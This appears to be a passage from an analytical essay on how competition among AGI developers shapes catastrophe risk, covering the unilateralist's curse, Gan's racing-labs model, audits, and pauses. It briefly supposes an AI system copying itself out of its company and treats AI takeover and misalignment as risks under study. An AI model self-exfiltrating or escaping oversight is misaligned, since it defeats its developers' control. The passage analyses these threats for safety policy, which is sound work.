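| All are equally likely to win | 5%, 15%, 25% | One in three each | 15% |
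| Laxer developers win more often | 5%, 15%, 25% | 20%, 30%, 50% | 18% |
| A second careful developer replaces the lax one | 5%, 15%, 5% | One in three each | About 8% |
| Rivalry pushes everyone to the same level | 20%, 20%, 20% | Makes no difference | 20% |
| Rivalry adds five points to each | 10%, 20%, 30% | One in three each | 20% |

Replacing the lax developer with a careful one nearly halves the risk when developers act on their own values. It achieves nothing when rivalry pushes every developer's risk to 20%, because the newcomer's risk would soon reach 20% too. If rivalry instead adds five percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk is again 20%, but the same swap would lower it to about 13%. So competition can make AGI much more dangerous, but it makes the type of developer irrelevant only if it also makes developers more alike.

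The increase from 15% to 18% comes instead from the lax developer winning more often. No developer in that row has become less careful, but the lax one gains an advantage by spending less time on tests.

The real spread could be wider than in this example. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if safety work gets the most support he considers, and at 75% if it gets almost none. These are one researcher's judgements, and they compare circumstances rather than types of developer. But if he is even roughly right, the amount of safety work greatly affects the risk.

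### The unilateralist's curse

Developers with the same values and skill can still disagree about how dangerous AGI is, and the most optimistic of them may decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each acts only if they estimate that the step would do more good than harm. These estimates contain random errors, so a harmful step will be taken if even one person overestimates its value badly enough.

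Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative, and let F(d) be the chance that a person's error is below d. One person wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V). With N people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose all AGI developers agree that a release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 10%, and that the true chance is 20%. Their estimates average 20%, with about two-thirds falling between 10% and 30%.

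| Number of developers | Chance that at least one releases | Lowest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 82% | 5% |

Developers can misjudge safety even if none of them is selfish, biased or in a race. Bostrom and colleagues point out that as a group grows, the average of its estimates usually gets more accurate, but its most favourable estimate gets less accurate. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that thinks its system is safe will spend less time testing it and finish sooner.

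The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos, is one of their historical examples. He realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He was right about the weapon but later decided he had overestimated the German threat. AGI developers could make the same mistake about a rival.

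The formula probably exaggerates the problem for AGI, because it assumes independent errors. AI companies read the same research, use similar tests and hire each other's staff. If they all made the same error, ten companies would be no more likely than one to release a dangerous system, but no company would disagree and warn the others.

A developer could correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if every rival had looked at a similar system and decided to wait. In one of the paper's examples, each of four decision-makers should act only if the benefit seems to exceed zero by one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence or holding a majority vote among those able to act, but they note that such a vote would leave out anyone who had judged the project too dangerous and so never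 developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among companies close to AGI would have the same problem.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse: if a slowdown needs every developer to cooperate, the one that most underestimates the benefits of slowing down can end it for all of them.

The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. The objection is a good reason not to silence whistleblowers at AI companies. It is a much weaker defence of releasing an AGI, because a society can recover from a leak it regrets but might not recover from a system it can't switch off.

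### Risk per AGI and risk per year

The percentages in these examples are conditional risks, which assume that somebody builds AGI. The risk per year also depends on how soon that happens. If the conditional risk is 20% and the dangerous period lasts ten years, the average risk is about 2% a year. If competition shortens that period to two years, the average rises to about 11% a year, even though AGI is no more dangerous. The conditional risk rises only if the shorter period also makes developers less careful or leaves them too little time to find the faults.

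A low monthly risk can add up to a high total risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, discusses limiting each company to about a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe. With three companies, that adds up to about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. Prolonging the dangerous period under this limit could increase the total risk unless the monthly risk also fell.

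Many published figures mix the two kinds. A 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century might mean that AGI is certain to arrive and has a 10% conditional risk, or that it has an even chance of arriving and a 20% conditional risk. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* warns that such one-time probabilities are not equivalent to the yearly or per-event limits that other industries use.

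### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan's model of competing labs includes both the danger of AGI and the incentives to hurry. Three identical labs divide their computing power, which doubles every six months, between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets 5%, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year's worth cuts all later danger by about 64%. A slower lab therefore has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

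A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, half of the industry's value goes to one winner. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time.

To measure danger, Gan adds up the monthly risks over the whole period. A total of H corresponds to a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a total of 139 points (H = 1.39) means a 75% chance. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay takes at least 8.3 points off the total. This figure is the sum of three incentives to hurry:

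- Discounting adds 0.25 points, because profits are worth slightly less if they arrive a month later.
- Harm to others adds 0.5 points, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of taking the prize from its rivals.

A common rule that moved all the labs together would leave only the 0.25 points for discounting.

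In Gan's model, competition supplies about nine-tenths of a lab's incentive not to delay. That share comes from his assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, not from a measurement. At that speed, a month's delay would reduce the danger by 8.3 points. Discounting and harm to others can account for only 0.75 points of the reduction a lab forgoes by not waiting, so Gan made competition strong enough to account for the rest.

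The contest's effect on the chance of catastrophe also depends on the order of the calculation. The chance is 75% when labs race, 69 percentage points higher than under a common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap. If the labs first start counting the harm to others, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the incentives multiply, so a lab that ignores most of the danger will respond more strongly to any prize.

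These results depend on the 75% starting figure, which the AI Futures Project offered only as an example. With a 25% chance instead, the contest accounts for an average of 44% of the gap over the two orders. Below about 12%, discounting and disregard for others are enough in the model to make labs hurry this much without a contest. In surveys cited by Gan, the typical AI researcher's estimate is 5% to 10%. Labs that believed such figures might therefore hurry this much even without competition, so optimism could explain part of what looks like competition's effect.

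| Situation in the model, starting from 75% | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One of three labs almost stops | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 47% |
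| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, the chance of a serious mistake falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule achieves. Most of this comes from the lab's own system, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if the other labs had not reacted. Every lab here adds to the danger and can remove its own part, unlike in Polborn's game, where a strict developer protects nobody because only the loosest system matters.

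In this model, complete openness ends the competition, whereas Bostrom, as discussed earlier, worried that openness would intensify it. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies would probably publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

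Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which calls for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The accord doesn't slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. But if audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. A common rule with the same share for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

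This is a limited test of the Accord because the model leaves out how well auditors catch faults. The model also gives all three labs the same values and beliefs, so the results cannot show whether competition matters more than the type of developer.

### Whether anyone can catch the error

A plan on Anthropic's alignment science blog describes how a developer might catch an error before release. The company would audit a model repeatedly during training, using several methods at once. If it saw signs of misalignment, it would look for the cause, rewind training to an earlier point and try again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, it would change its plans.

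How well auditing and retraining works depends on how often training produces a safe model. Suppose that one attempt in five produces a dangerous model, the audit catches 80% of dangerous models and never rejects a safe one, and the company tries again until a model passes. The model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If four attempts in five produce a dangerous model, the chance rises to about 44% with the same audit, because more of the models being audited are dangerous. Competition also increases the risk if it pushes a company to accept a weaker audit. If one attempt in five produces a dangerous model but the audit catches only 20% of them, the chance is about 17%.

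After release, developers may still learn from failures that fall short of disaster. If three systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that this calculation is misleading, because a developer that sees one system make a competent attempt to copy itself out of the company will watch similar systems more closely or withdraw them. The argument depends on the developer reacting, and organizations don't always react to warnings. After the first 737 MAX crash, the regulator let the aircraft keep flying despite a worrying risk estimate.

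Caution can therefore lower the risk both before and after release. In the example with three equally matched developers, if the careful one would catch and reverse 60% of its faults after release, the middling one 40% and the lax one 20%, the overall risk falls from 15% to about 10%. The lax developer accounts for nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk.

A serious mistake is still possible after a first release goes well. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the first AGI might be safe enough while a more powerful successor is not. A developer that took a risk and was lucky may also conclude that its methods work and take a bigger risk next time.

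### When more caution does not buy more safety

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls this "capabilities externalities" and gives the example of truthfulness, since training a model to be more truthful can make it better at many other tasks. A careful developer might therefore bring AGI closer and leave less time to solve the remaining safety problems. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes companies presenting capability gains as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise whenever a model gets more capable. A developer could score well on such tests without sacrificing anything for safety.

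The AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities, which would make a required minimum of safety spending hard to enforce. It projects that a company putting 25% of its computing power into safety research would get as much capability progress from that work as from putting another 5% into capability research. It proposes that companies publish their safety research, so that any company presenting capability research as safety research would help its competitors.

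In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), slowing down without learning anything about safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. Gan stresses that nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In his scenario, the final system's risk would be more than fifty times the limit without safety research. Bringing it within the limit would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the schedule allows 30 months in total. If safety research were only half as productive as he assumes, no plan could meet both the limit and the deadline.

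How developers use a delay can matter more than its length. When the labs in the table delay by a year under a common rule and keep safety research at 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. In Gan's other plan, the labs stop developing for a year, put all their computing power into safety, and then resume development at the old pace while keeping most of their computing power on safety. The chance then falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than he assumes. The labs' computing power has grown fourfold by the time they resume, so development at the old pace takes an eighth of it instead of half. Customers would get nothing from the labs until the work was finished, and the plan assumes that lessons from weaker models will still apply to stronger ones. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the process, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI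 could help with the research.

Finally, a careful leader may wait so long that a lax rival overtakes it. Suppose the leader's AGI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster now, and six months of tests would halve that. The rival's AGI has a 25% chance. If q is the chance that the rival finishes first during those six months, waiting gives an overall risk of

(1 − q) × 5% + q × 25%

If the leader waits, the overall chance of a disaster is below 10% only if q, the chance of being overtaken, is below 25%. With a safer rival, whose AGI had a 15% chance of causing a disaster, waiting would keep the overall chance below 10% even if q were almost 50%. A careful leader therefore has less time for tests when its rivals are less careful.

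Leaders may be able to pause for longer than their present lead suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Better security against theft would lengthen that period, and the leader could improve its security during the pause.
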